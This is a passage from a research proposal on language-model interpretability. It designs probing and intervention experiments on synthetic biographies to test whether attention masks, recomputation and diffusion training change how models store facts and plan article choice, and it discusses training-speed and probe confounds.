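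The question-first prompts help interpret outcome 1. If B's readability fell from 0.85 to about 0.45 when the question came first, seeing the question would be enough to make the lookup selective. If it stayed at 0.85, the mask would seem to have its effect mainly through training. B uses the same weights for both orders, and it may have learned to look up everything because it had no question to guide it in half of its training prompts.

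### Adding recomputation and planning

Comparing the four models can't show whether storing states matters, because each answer takes a single pass. Testing this requires two more versions of C, trained on sentences with two answers, such as "Anya Briar Forger was born in Princeton and works for Meta". For both versions, the loss covers only the two answers, and the second question varies between sentences.

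One version processes "Anya Briar Forger was born in" once, stores the states, and uses them unchanged when it later predicts "Meta". The other reruns the whole text with bidirectional attention before each answer, as ENTP does before each token. In the storing version, the loss on "Meta" trains a state at "Forger" that the model computed before the second question appeared, whereas in the recomputing version it trains only the new state. If reusing stored states encourages early lookups, the storing version should hold more attributes that it has not yet been asked about when it answers the first question. The recomputing version needs only two passes per sentence, so it takes much less compute than full ENTP training.

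The planning task can use the same people. One of the six attributes is occupation, with 50 values that take "a" and 50 that take "an". For half of the people, the training text always gives the occupation without an article, as in "Occupation of Anya Briar Forger: accountant". For the other half, it also includes sentences such as "Carlos Jameson Stokes is a baker". At test time, the model has to complete "Anya Briar Forger is" with two tokens, which it always generates from left to right.

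The split prevents the model from memorising an article for each person. The model has never read "an" in connection with Forger's job, so it can write "an" reliably only by using the word "accountant" before writing it. Another result from Allen-Zhu and Li suggests that models can transfer this sort of pattern between people. When they added 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%.

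Choosing the right article would be a good sign of planning, but the causal test should follow. The experimenter changes only the part of the state that the occupation probe reads, from "accountant" to "baker", and checks whether the article and the noun change together. Supplying "a" without this change is a useful control, as in the tests on decoders. D receives two mask tokens after "is", so it could also represent "accountant" at the second one while it fills in the first. The same intervention can test that position.

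### How the results could mislead

The models don't get equal amounts of training from the same text. A has a loss at every position, while B and C have one per sentence. D learns to link a person to a fact mostly when the answer is masked and the name is visible. If the masking ratio varies evenly between 0 and 1 and the name has three tokens, the answer is masked and the whole name visible in only 5% of passes:

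∫₀¹ t(1 − t)³ dt = 1/20

LLaDA's 1/t weighting gives those passes more influence but doesn't make up the whole difference. Xue and colleagues also found that their any-order decoder initially learned much more slowly than a left-to-right one with the same architecture. The experimenter should therefore compare the models twice, once after the same number of updates and once when each can answer 99% of the questions. B and C have the same number of scored tokens, so this problem mainly affects comparisons with A and D.

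Even so, B and C may not learn the facts equally fast, and a fact that a model never learned can't appear in its subject state. It would help to train for a long time and to score only facts that all four models answer correctly in both orders. A later paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), reports that architectures differ less in how much they store once each person has appeared more than 100 times. But long training might also change where a model looks facts up, so the probes are worth repeating at several checkpoints.

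The choice of probe could create or hide a difference between B and C. A linear probe will miss an employer that the state encodes nonlinearly, and C may encode employers this way more often than B does. A more powerful probe, such as a small neural network, would find the employer but might also pick up faint traces that the model never uses, pushing every score towards 0.90. If B and C differ with a linear probe but not with a small neural network, the mask affects how the state encodes the facts rather than whether it contains them. With either kind of probe, the score should fall to 0.01 after shuffling the attributes among people and retraining.

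Spare capacity could also hide an effect of the mask. Six attributes with 100 values each amount to only about 40 bits, so C might look up all of them because it has room for them. Repeating the experiment with narrower models, or with 20 attributes per person, would show whether C becomes selective when capacity is limited.

The planning task is the most obviously at risk of failing, because small models may not plan at all. If all four models choose the article at random, we could learn nothing about masks or losses from their equal scores. The smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a" in Hanna and Ameisen's test, although the equal numbers of "a" and "an" here should make the task easier to learn. Ok and Lee similarly set aside their small Mamba models because they scored close to chance on the multiple-choice questions. A sensible rule is to compare planning only between models that choose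 the right article for at least 80% of the people whose training sentences contained no article, and to train larger models if fewer than two models reach that score.
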